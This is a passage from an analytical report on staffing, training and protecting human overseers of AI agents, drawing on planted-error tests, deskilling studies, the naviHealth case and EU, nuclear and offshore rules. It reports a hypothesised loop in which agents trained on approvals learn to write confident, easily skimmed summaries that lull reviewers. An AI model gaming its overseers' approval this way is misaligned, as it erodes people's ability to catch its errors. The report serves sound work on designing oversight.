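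A deployer can find the limit by planting errors. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. The chain could replace two of the officer's 12 random cases each day with invented unfair rejections, which the software would prevent from reaching anyone. If she caught 20 of the 40 she saw over four working weeks, her true detection rate would probably be between 35% and 65%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish her from Anthropic's testers, who caught 14%, but too wide to show whether a new screen had raised her rate from 50% to 60%. Larger teams would get clearer results and could compare cases from before and after a break.

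Planted errors also give an overseer something to find, which may keep her attentive when real errors are rare. But they leave her time for only ten genuine random checks a day, and they measure only how well she catches the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If her manager uses the results to punish her, she may start looking for the tests instead of unfair rejections, so it is better to treat a low score first as evidence about her workload and her screen.

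### Making the job bearable

An overseer who is well rested and has a light workload can still find the job so dull or pointless that she stops trying. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what people need from oversight work. They ran four workshops with small groups of psychologists and computer scientists, who supervised an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

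Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and check there, or to make sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. Some also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Deployers should be careful with this last preference, because those tests are not necessarily the ones where an error would do the most harm.

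Faas and colleagues identified four needs from the discussions: to understand one's role and tasks, to see how the AI reaches its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. They connected these with SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master skills, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The recruitment officer's original job met almost none of these criteria. She would be better off if she could choose some of the rejections she examines, learn which of her corrections were right, and discuss hard cases with a colleague. A second officer could discuss those cases with her as well as cover for her.

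The workshops show what a few experts wanted after a short session, which is not evidence that people with better-designed jobs catch more errors or stay attentive for months. Both effects are plausible, but a deployer would have to measure them, perhaps by planting errors.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The alarm benchmarks do not transfer to AI overseers, even where the numbers seem to match. An alarm goes off when a pressure or temperature passes a limit that somebody has set in advance as dangerous. An unfair rejection crosses no such limit and looks like a fair one until somebody reads the application. The recruitment officer's 48 cases in an eight-hour day come to exactly one every ten minutes, but an operator responding to an alarm is directed to a known problem, while the officer must first work out whether there is one. A quiet screen is a good sign in a refinery with working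 instruments, but the officer's screen may be quiet only because the automated check is missing problems.

Control rooms also change more slowly than AI deployments. The pipeline rule requires companies to coordinate with control-room staff when they plan physical changes to equipment, and building a second reactor takes years. A deployer can start 50 more agents in a minute, and an update by the designer can change how they all behave overnight, so a staffing level that passed its test in January may be too low in February. The chain would have to repeat the test after each significant update or change in volume, whereas a chemical plant might repeat it only when it reorganised its teams.

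Some nuclear regulation has moved away from fixed crews. NRC guidance explains how its staff should assess requests for exemptions from the crew table, because automation and new reactor designs will probably change the size of crews and the work they do. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, part of a newer set of rules for commercial reactors in the Code of Federal Regulations, has no such table. Where safety depends on the operators' actions, the company must submit a staffing plan, support it with studies of what people can do, and get the NRC's approval. Operators must still be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they work.

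This approach suits AI better than a universal ratio of agents to overseers, because supervising 20 agents that reschedule deliveries may be easier than supervising one that rejects job applicants. But a company can write an optimistic plan, and a regulator without the NRC's expertise may approve it. An inspector can count the people in a room much more easily than she can judge a workload study. Records of how many planted errors the overseers caught would give her firmer evidence.

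Limits on hours transfer far more directly, because a person in the twelfth hour of a shift is tired whether she is reviewing job applications or monitoring pipeline pressures. A recruitment officer's mistakes do less harm than a reactor operator's, which affects how much a deployer must spend to prevent them. But a maximum shift, a guaranteed break and a record of every exception cost little compared with a second team, and a deployer can adopt them before anyone knows how many agents each person should oversee.

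## Training overseers and keeping their skills

Even a rested recruitment officer with a manageable workload can miss an unfair rejection if she doesn't know recruitment well enough to judge the application herself. She also needs to know what the agent's scores mean, how to pause it, and how it tends to go wrong, such as by marking people down for career breaks. A course can teach her all of this before she starts. But her knowledge of the agent goes out of date whenever the designer updates the agent, and her knowledge of recruitment depends on practice, while the agent now does most of the work that gave her that practice. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary training, but does not say how often overseers must renew it.

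### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Operators of automated plants lose skill through disuse, yet they have to take over in the unusual situations that demand the most skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same is happening to people who supervise AI agents, and that current agent design makes it worse.

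An agent's user has fewer occasions to look for evidence or work a problem out for herself. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent may then get worse too. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, and if developers count her approvals as successes, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make users even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

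They want designers to add some friction. An agent's software could:

- ask the overseer to record her own verdict before she sees the agent's
- let her decide whether to see the agent's recommendation at all
- ask her, when a lot is at stake, what evidence would change her mind
- group related actions so that she can judge them together
- track whether she spends less time on reviews while approving as much as ever.

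Deployers would have overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and would teach them which errors to expect and how to notice when their attention flags. Deployers would also rotate people between tasks, plant known errors, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking overseers is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. An overseer who knows that the software times her reviews can wait before she clicks. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) observes that most research in this area proposes design requirements without testing them. The case for the programme therefore depends heavily on whether people do lose skill.

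### Doctors who used AI on some days and not on others

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

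The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something other than AI lowered the rate. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

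A Norwegian trial has since produced contrary evidence. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
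|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. By a rough calculation from its margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not raised their rate either, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had gained months of experience by then, which could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held up over three years.

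The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. A loss that fades would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge, since doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused.

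Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise. The Norwegian trial gives the objection more support than they allow, at least for experts. Still, even a temporary loss of skill would be a problem for an overseer if it lasted as long as the AI was in use, because that is when she has to do her job.

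The Polish study also casts doubt on the most obvious remedy, regular practice without AI. After they began using AI, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, but their detection rate fell. That is far more unaided practice than most overseers could expect to get, so a deployer cannot assume that practice is enough, though it may be necessary.

### Beginners who let AI do the work

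People who use AI from the start may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none had used before. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could consult a chat assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

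The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average and was not significantly faster. (Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill that someone checking an AI's code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

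Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not test longer-term retention. The assistant was a chatbot that responded only when prompted, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which need less input, to harm learning more.

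*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other experiments, whose results are mixed. Bastani and colleagues compared about a thousand secondary-school students with and without an AI mathematics tutor. The ordinary tutor lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%, but a version that offered hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In a study of 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gain went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, and most of it remained a week later. Fan thinks the outcome depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, though no experiment in the review assigned that at random.

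Most of these participants were learning a subject, not supervising a machine, so a deployer can sensibly draw only a limited conclusion from the results. A new recruitment officer can ask an AI to explain an employment contract or an unfamiliar qualification, but she should decide each application herself while she is learning.

### What pilots and reactor operators must practise

Pilots and reactor operators also spend much of their time watching automation, and US law sets requirements for their skills. The airline rules are in *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* and *Subpart N—Training Program*, both on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. LegalFix's *§ 121.441* covers captains' checks, and eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* covers reactor operators.

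| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Recent work | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter |
| Return after a lapse | Three supervised take-offs and landings, including a simulated engine failure | 40 supervised hours, including a tour of the plant and shift handovers |
| Rare events | Manual flying with unreliable airspeed, stalls and recovery from upsets every 24 months; bounced landings every 36 | Loss of coolant or electrical power every year; failure of an automatic control system every two years |
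| Tests | For captains, a check every 12 months, and another check or a simulator course within the past 6 | An operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle of up to 24 months |

Recent work is not enough to keep an operator's skills, because she could sit through seven quiet shifts without touching a manual control. The nuclear rule therefore lists 27 manoeuvres and faults for operators to practise, including controlling the reactor's water supply by hand. They can practise on a simulator what they cannot safely try on a real reactor, provided that the simulator's controls closely resemble the plant's. A plant may replace the list with its own programme, based on an analysis of the job, if the NRC approves. eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, part of a newer set of rules, requires an operator who fails the two-yearly exam to leave licensed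 duties until she has retrained and passed.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, recommends that institutions require similar practice of knowledge workers who use AI. Practice at fixed intervals would not be enough for an agent's overseers, who also need new training after every significant update.

### The content of a training duty

If the retail chain accepts that it must keep its officer competent, it can begin by having her judge applications without the agent's help. Recording her own decision before seeing the agent's would add little work, since she has to read the applications anyway. But her random sample contains only applications that the agent rejected, so she would know its decision even if its score were hidden. The chain would have to mix in some that the agent accepted. Reviewing ten of each per week, at six minutes apiece, would take her two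 hours.

The chain would also have to make sure she works unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite a stricter warning.

The officer also needs to practise taking over. The chain could stage a fault on a copy of the system and have her notice it, pause the agent, find the emails still waiting to go out and reopen the affected applications. She would then have to decide what to do about the rest of the day's 1,200 applications, of which she can judge 48 by hand. The first drill may well show that the chain has no workable manual procedure, which better training for one officer would not fix.

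The officer depends on the designer for examples of past failures, because the designer hears about faults from all its customers. The designer should pass on cases that reviewers elsewhere missed and explain what they could have noticed. An officer who has seen an agent mistake parental leave for unemployment will know to look for that mistake. The chain should include some faults she has not met before, or she may learn to recognise a short list of faults and trust everything else.

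None of this proves that she still catches errors, so the chain has to test her. The test needs fair rejections as well as unfair ones, because otherwise she could get full marks by objecting to everything. It should also show her the agent's verdict in some cases and hide it in others. If she does well only when the verdict is hidden, she can judge an application but defers to the agent. She then needs a different screen or more time, not another course on recruitment. If she does badly either way, she needs retraining.

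With 40 unfair rejections of each kind, the chain could only just distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 60%. Adding an equal number of fair rejections brings the total to 160 cases, or 16 hours of work a year. A decline as small as the one in Poland, which took 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors to detect, would not show up in one person's results, so a deployer with many overseers should pool their scores. An officer who clearly fails should stop overseeing until she has retrained and passed, as a reactor operator would. In the meantime, the chain must find a qualified substitute or pause the rejections.

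### Paying for skills that junior jobs used to teach

Two hours of practice a week is 5% of a 40-hour job, and the chain has to allow for it when deciding how many officers it needs. It would be hard to justify making the officer practise in her own time, because she would be giving up rest to maintain a skill that mainly benefits applicants and the chain. US airlines have to provide the instructors and training facilities themselves. A deployer that saves on salaries by automating can reasonably do the same, as part of its duty to preserve people's ability to intervene. The designer can build a practice mode once for all its customers.

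Refresher training is for people who already have the skill. The officer learned to judge applications during her years as a junior recruiter, doing work that the agent now does. Fan cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks keeps juniors from learning skills that people pick up only on the job, along with early studies in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors. If less junior hiring leads to a shortage of overseers, the shortage might take a decade to appear, and by then the chain might have nobody qualified to replace its officer.

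Each employer has a reason to leave training to others, because a trainee can take her skills to a competitor that trained no one. Regulators could require every large deployer to train its share of newcomers or pay into a common fund. In the meantime, the chain could keep one trainee post. A trainee who spends 60% of her day on applications, at 12 minutes each, could judge 24 a day, or 2% of the total, with the officer checking her work. The chain could also compare her decisions with the agent's.

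A finance director may ask why the chain should pay someone to do slowly what the agent does in seconds, especially if agents keep improving. Mitchell and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. That may be true, but it does not show that a trained person would catch the failures. The officer's test results are better evidence of whether one would. If overseers who practise regularly still miss most of the planted errors, even with more time and a better screen, the chain should stop relying on them and find another way to protect applicants.

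## Authority to override and protection from reprisal

A skilled overseer can still let an unfair rejection through because stopping it would get her into trouble. Suppose the recruitment officer notices that the agent has begun rejecting people who took time off to care for a relative. She understands the fault, has time to deal with it, and has a working pause button. But the chain opens a new store in two weeks, her bonus depends on filling its vacancies, and her fixed-term contract ends in March. When a colleague paused the agent last spring, he had to explain himself to the head of sales. She may well conclude that she isn't sure enough to pause the agent.

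### Permission, practical authority and security

The officer's job description gives her *formal permission* to override the agent. She has *practical authority* only if she can use that permission at once, without anyone else's approval and without damaging her own results. She also needs *security*, meaning that nobody will later dismiss, demote or sideline her for using it. The chain can grant permission in one sentence, but practical authority requires changes to the software and to how managers judge her work. Security depends on what those managers do months afterwards, so a promise from them does little to protect her unless somebody else can enforce it.

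Requiring a second approval is the simplest way to take practical authority away from an overseer. If a manager needs 20 minutes to approve a stop, the online shop's agent, running at full speed, takes another 400 actions in the meantime. The manager may also refuse, although he has not looked at the cases that the overseer reviewed.

Targets can have the same effect without mentioning overrides. Suppose the officer must write a ten-minute justification whenever she overrides the agent, but can approve its decision with one click. Six overrides take an hour of writing, in which she could have reviewed ten more cases. If her manager counts only cases reviewed, she looks slower each time she corrects a mistake. The chain could fix this by crediting her with the extra time, or by asking for a one-line reason and requesting more only when a reviewer needs it.

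A deployer can also measure whether its overseers feel free to act. If the officer records her own verdict before she sees the agent's, as some researchers recommend for keeping skills sharp, the software can compare it with her final decision. Suppose she disagreed with the agent in 20 cases last month and overrode it in 8. The agent's reasons may have persuaded her in some of the other 12, but if she still thinks those rejections were unfair, she needs more authority or more security rather than more training. Someone other than her manager should ask her about these cases, or she will soon learn to record the verdict she expects the agent to give.

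### Staying within one per cent

A reported case from American health insurance shows how targets can discourage staff from overriding an algorithm. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with about six million others in a database. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, cites reporting by the health news site STAT on naviHealth's internal documents. According to that reporting, the company set staff a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm had projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor said. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is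 a guide and does not decide coverage.

A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgement. On a projected stay of 20 days, it is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, a case manager with 50 such patients could allow ten extra days in total, which would not cover even one patient who needed two more weeks. A case manager held to this target might be formally allowed to recommend a longer stay, and might know that the patient needed it, but she would risk her job by doing so.

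Her judgement matters more if few patients challenge a decision. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that about 90% of the denials they appealed were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% isn't the algorithm's error rate, although it is often quoted as such. But if the 0.2% figure is right, about 998 patients in 1,000 had to rely on somebody inside the company to notice a mistake.

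The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge let some claims go ahead, according to Law360's case page, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that these claims rest on coverage documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

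Since then the two sides have mostly disputed evidence. In September 2025 the court refused to let UnitedHealth begin with an inquiry into the named patients alone. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over a much wider set of records, including any that show whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, as Law360 reports. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can cover all affected patients. UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence based on the rule that courts may not second-guess rates approved by a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, objects that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. By then the court had not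 ruled on whether the algorithm replaced doctors.

The families' surviving claims concern what UnitedHealthcare promised its members. The families could win on all of them without the court deciding whether an employer may discipline a case manager who departs from an algorithm's prediction.

### What the Platform Work Directive protects

One European law deals with such discipline directly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that use algorithms to organise work such as deliveries and taxi rides. The algorithms may assign jobs, set pay or suspend a courier's account. Article 10 requires each platform to:

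- employ enough people to oversee and evaluate the individual decisions that its automated systems take or support
- ensure that these people have the competence, training and authority to do so, including authority to override a decision
- review the effects of such decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives
- change a system, or stop using it, where this is necessary to prevent further violations of workers' rights or a high risk of discrimination
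- have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

Under the Directive, overseers "shall enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires authority and support for overseers, but it has no such protection. The Directive does not require the overseer to have been right, and "other adverse treatment" could plausibly include a lost bonus or a move to night shifts. The phrase might also cover a target like naviHealth's, but courts have yet to interpret it.

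Overseers have weaker protection when they need to prove a reprisal. A platform that dismisses an overseer will rarely cite her overrides as the reason. Under Article 23, once couriers or drivers who claim their rights under the Directive establish facts that suggest a reprisal, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. The article covers people who perform platform work but does not mention the overseers in the platform's office. An overseer therefore depends on national employment law for help with proof and for compensation.

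A platform that breaches Article 10 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, which is the highest limit in EU data protection law. But data protection authorities enforce the article only "as far as data-protection matters are concerned", and it is unclear whether dismissing an overseer counts as a data protection matter. National labour authorities may have to act instead.

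Article 11 leaves a further gap. It gives a courier the right to discuss a decision with a contact person, who must also have competence, training and authority, but it does not repeat the protection from dismissal. A contact person who keeps telling couriers that the algorithm was wrong could argue that she is exercising oversight under Article 10, but a careful national law would settle in advance whether she is protected.

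Few countries have such a law yet. All but four governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, the news site EUobserver reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the Directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. In Germany, the chamber that represents the federal states was still asking the government for a draft bill in the autumn, according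 to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and employees generally cannot enforce one against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. In most of the EU, an overseer at a delivery platform cannot yet rely on Article 10 if her employer dismisses her. The Directive sets minimum rights, so the late countries could go further and give overseers the same help with proof that couriers get.

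None of this would protect the recruitment officer, because a retail chain that hires its own staff is not a labour platform. Yet she seems to need no less protection than someone who supervises an algorithm for couriers, because other people rely on both of them to object, whatever kind of company they work for.

### Reactors and oil rigs

A long-standing US nuclear regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids plant owners and their contractors from punishing employees for certain activities. These include reporting a possible safety violation to the employer or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and refusing to do something that nuclear law forbids, provided that the employee has told the employer why it is illegal.

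An employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and may win reinstatement, back pay and compensation. She has to show that her protected activity contributed to the reprisal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without that activity. The NRC can separately fine the plant or act against its licence.

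The rule is more useful as a model for proof than for deciding which acts to protect. An AI system's mistakes are often lawful, or nobody can tell in the moment whether they are. The recruitment officer may suspect only that the agent is misreading career breaks. If she had to identify an illegal act before she could safely pause the agent, she would usually wait. Whistleblower laws, including those that cover staff at AI companies, have a similar limit because they mostly protect people who report a danger. They may not protect an officer who stops a rejection without telling anyone why. Where such a law applies, she is safer if she also reports her reasons.

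Section 250.1930 of the US offshore regulations requires oil companies to give each person on a rig the authority to stop work, or decline a task, when they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious environmental harm. Workers must be able to do this "without fear of reprisal", and whoever receives the order must comply immediately. Work resumes only when the person in overall charge decides that the danger has passed.

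| | Platform Work Directive | US nuclear rule | US offshore rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Overseers of automated systems at labour platforms | Employees of nuclear plants and their contractors | Everyone working on the rig |
| Protected act | Overseeing, including overriding a decision | Reporting a violation or refusing to commit one | Stopping work in imminent danger |
| Remedy for the worker | Left to national law | Reinstatement, lost pay and compensation | None in the rule itself |

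Giving people formal authority of this kind does not ensure that they use it. The offshore rule followed the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The companies involved already had stop-work policies, and federal investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings among the contributing causes. In a survey of the crew a few weeks before the explosion, 46% said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission on the disaster.

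The survey does not prove that fear kept the crew from stopping. It covered colleagues' fears of reporting, and the crew had also misread a pressure test, so they may not have realised how much danger they were in. But a company whose workers are this worried has good reason to doubt that its policy works. Companies seldom publish how often people stop a job, so it is hard to say how common silence is elsewhere.

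The nuclear rule has not always prevented retaliation either. In 1996, 14 years after it took effect, the NRC found serious problems in how the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut treated employees who raised safety concerns. It ordered the owner to have an independent party oversee how the company handled those concerns. An employee's complaint comes after the harm and takes courage to make. An outsider who watches how managers respond can notice a pattern that no single employee could prove.

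Toyota's factories suggest a way to make people less afraid to stop a system. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, which calls a team leader to her station. The line halts only if they cannot fix the problem within a short time. Pulling the cord is an ordinary request for help, so it does not mark her as a troublemaker. A pause button for an AI agent could likewise summon someone who understands the system, as long as the agent waits while the overseer and that person talk.

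### Distrusting the overseers too

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may fail to do the right thing even if their employers let them. They may lack competence, or they may have what Laux calls wrong incentives, such as boredom, lack of time or a financial interest. Democracies have elections, courts and divided powers because nobody fully trusts officials, and Laux proposes designing oversight on the same principle. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka, whose work Laux draws on, finds it paradoxical that building distrust into institutions gives people reason to trust them.

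Laux distinguishes two kinds of overseer. *First-degree* overseers can affect the original decision, like the officer who blocks a rejection before it goes out. *Second-degree* overseers come in afterwards to audit, review or hear appeals. He then derives six principles:

- **Justification:** whoever relies on overseers should produce evidence, ideally from tests, that they can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors should rotate, so that they do not go easy on a client to win repeat business.
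- **Collective decisions:** several people should decide together, because it is harder to corrupt a group than one person.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no oversight body should hold all the power, and each should face checks from others.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people whom a decision harms should be able to appeal and, perhaps, to sue.
- **Transparency:** the public should be able to see whether a human is really involved and how well overseers perform in tests.

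The principles of periodical mandates and limited competence apply only to second-degree overseers. Laux expects every principle that applies to improve overseers' incentives, but he is less sure about their effect on competence. Rotation, for instance, may remove an auditor just as she has learned how a system fails. These expectations come from democratic theory, not experiments. Laux wrote the principles mainly for public bodies, though he thinks private companies could use them.

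Collective decisions could give the recruitment officer some security, because a manager would find it harder to punish three people who agreed than one who acted alone. Laux adds that a pair is almost always too small to gain much accuracy from pooling judgements, so a deployer that also wants better decisions should include a third person. But a group takes time to assemble, and requiring three people to agree before anyone can pause the agent would take away the officer's practical authority. An arrangement based on the offshore rule could let her pause the agent alone and have a panel of three decide when it restarts.

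Accountability rules need similar care. Laux suggests considering liability claims against overseers who fail through intent or negligence. If the officer could face a claim for a wrong override but hardly ever for a wrong approval, she would have one more reason to approve. Sterz and colleagues warn that compulsory reports on overrides may discourage overseers from overriding. Any duty to give reasons should therefore also apply to a sample of approvals.

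The naviHealth case also suggests extending the distrust to the employer. If the reports are accurate, the case managers' employer gave them the wrong incentives. An auditor who examined only the staff's decisions would have found them consistently close to the prediction and might have mistaken this for good work. Second-degree overseers should therefore review targets, bonuses and disciplinary records as well as decisions. In later work, Laux and Ruschemeier find that the AI Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A target that rewards agreement with the prediction is part of that context, and the deployer controls it.

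### Careless and prejudiced overrides

A manager could object that an officer who cannot be punished for overriding the agent has no reason to do it well. She might override out of habit, or to help a friend's application. Some evidence supports this worry. Laux describes experiments on *algorithm aversion*, in which people, including experts, preferred human predictions even after seeing that an algorithm was more accurate. Some aircraft manufacturers let the flight system overrule the pilot's input to prevent human error.

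Where tests show that people's overrides do more harm than good, a designer may be right to withhold the control, as long as something else protects the people at risk. The designer should make that decision openly and in advance. It is worse for a manager to keep the control but punish anyone who uses it, because applicants and regulators still believe that somebody can step in.

Protection for the overrides that remain need not make the officer immune from discipline. Under the US nuclear rule, an employee who has engaged in protected activity may still be disciplined for legitimate reasons. The officer's protection should likewise cover honest mistakes, but not favours or discrimination. To tell these apart, the chain has to review the quality of her overrides and count the right things.

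Suppose reviewers examine 200 of the agent's rejections, of which 20 were unfair, and compare how two officers handled them:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10 | 30 |
| Correct overrides | 9 | 17 |
| Needless overrides | 1 | 13 |
| Unfair rejections missed | 11 | 3 |

A manager who looks only at how often an override was correct will prefer Officer A, at 90% against 57%. But she let 11 unfair rejections through. Let L be the harm of a missed unfair rejection and K the cost of a needless override. The total cost of A's mistakes is 11L + K, and of B's, 3L + 13K. Officer B does better if

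8L > 12K

which means that a missed unfair rejection is more than one and a half times as bad as a needless override. If a needless override costs the chain half an hour of a recruiter's time, while an unfair rejection costs an applicant the chance of a job, B is clearly the better overseer. The balance shifts where an override can itself do serious harm, for example if it releases a large payment.

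The chain can use this difference to decide which overrides the officer can make alone. Pausing the agent or putting a rejection on hold usually does little damage, so she should be able to do either without a colleague's approval. Turning down someone the agent wanted to invite could let her own prejudice affect the decision, so it makes sense for a colleague to confirm the rejection.

The reviewers should not answer to anyone whose bonus depends on filling vacancies. They should review approvals as well as overrides, and judge each application without knowing what the agent or the officer decided. An officer who never overrides the agent then gets as much attention as one who constantly does. If the review finds a problem, the chain can respond as it would if she had scored low on the planted errors. It should decide whether to move her to other work based on the whole sample, never on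 the one Friday when she paused the agent before a store opening and turned out to be wrong.

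## How much oversight capacity must be built

A deployer can always add more oversight by hiring another reviewer or lengthening a hold. If secondary duties had no upper limit, nobody could fulfil them, so they would themselves violate "ought implies can". British safety law has dealt with this problem for more than 75 years by requiring employers to do what is *reasonably practicable*.

### A scale weighted towards safety

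The phrase gets its usual meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner's death. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every passage miners used to get to and from their work. According to a legal advice charity's case summary (CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017)), an owner who failed to do so was liable unless they proved that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner need not do everything "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

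In symbols, let C be the cost of a measure, R the value of the harm it would prevent, and d the number of times cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion is gross. The employer owes the measure if

C ≤ dR

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets d at 1. Asquith's test sets it higher, but he gave no figure.

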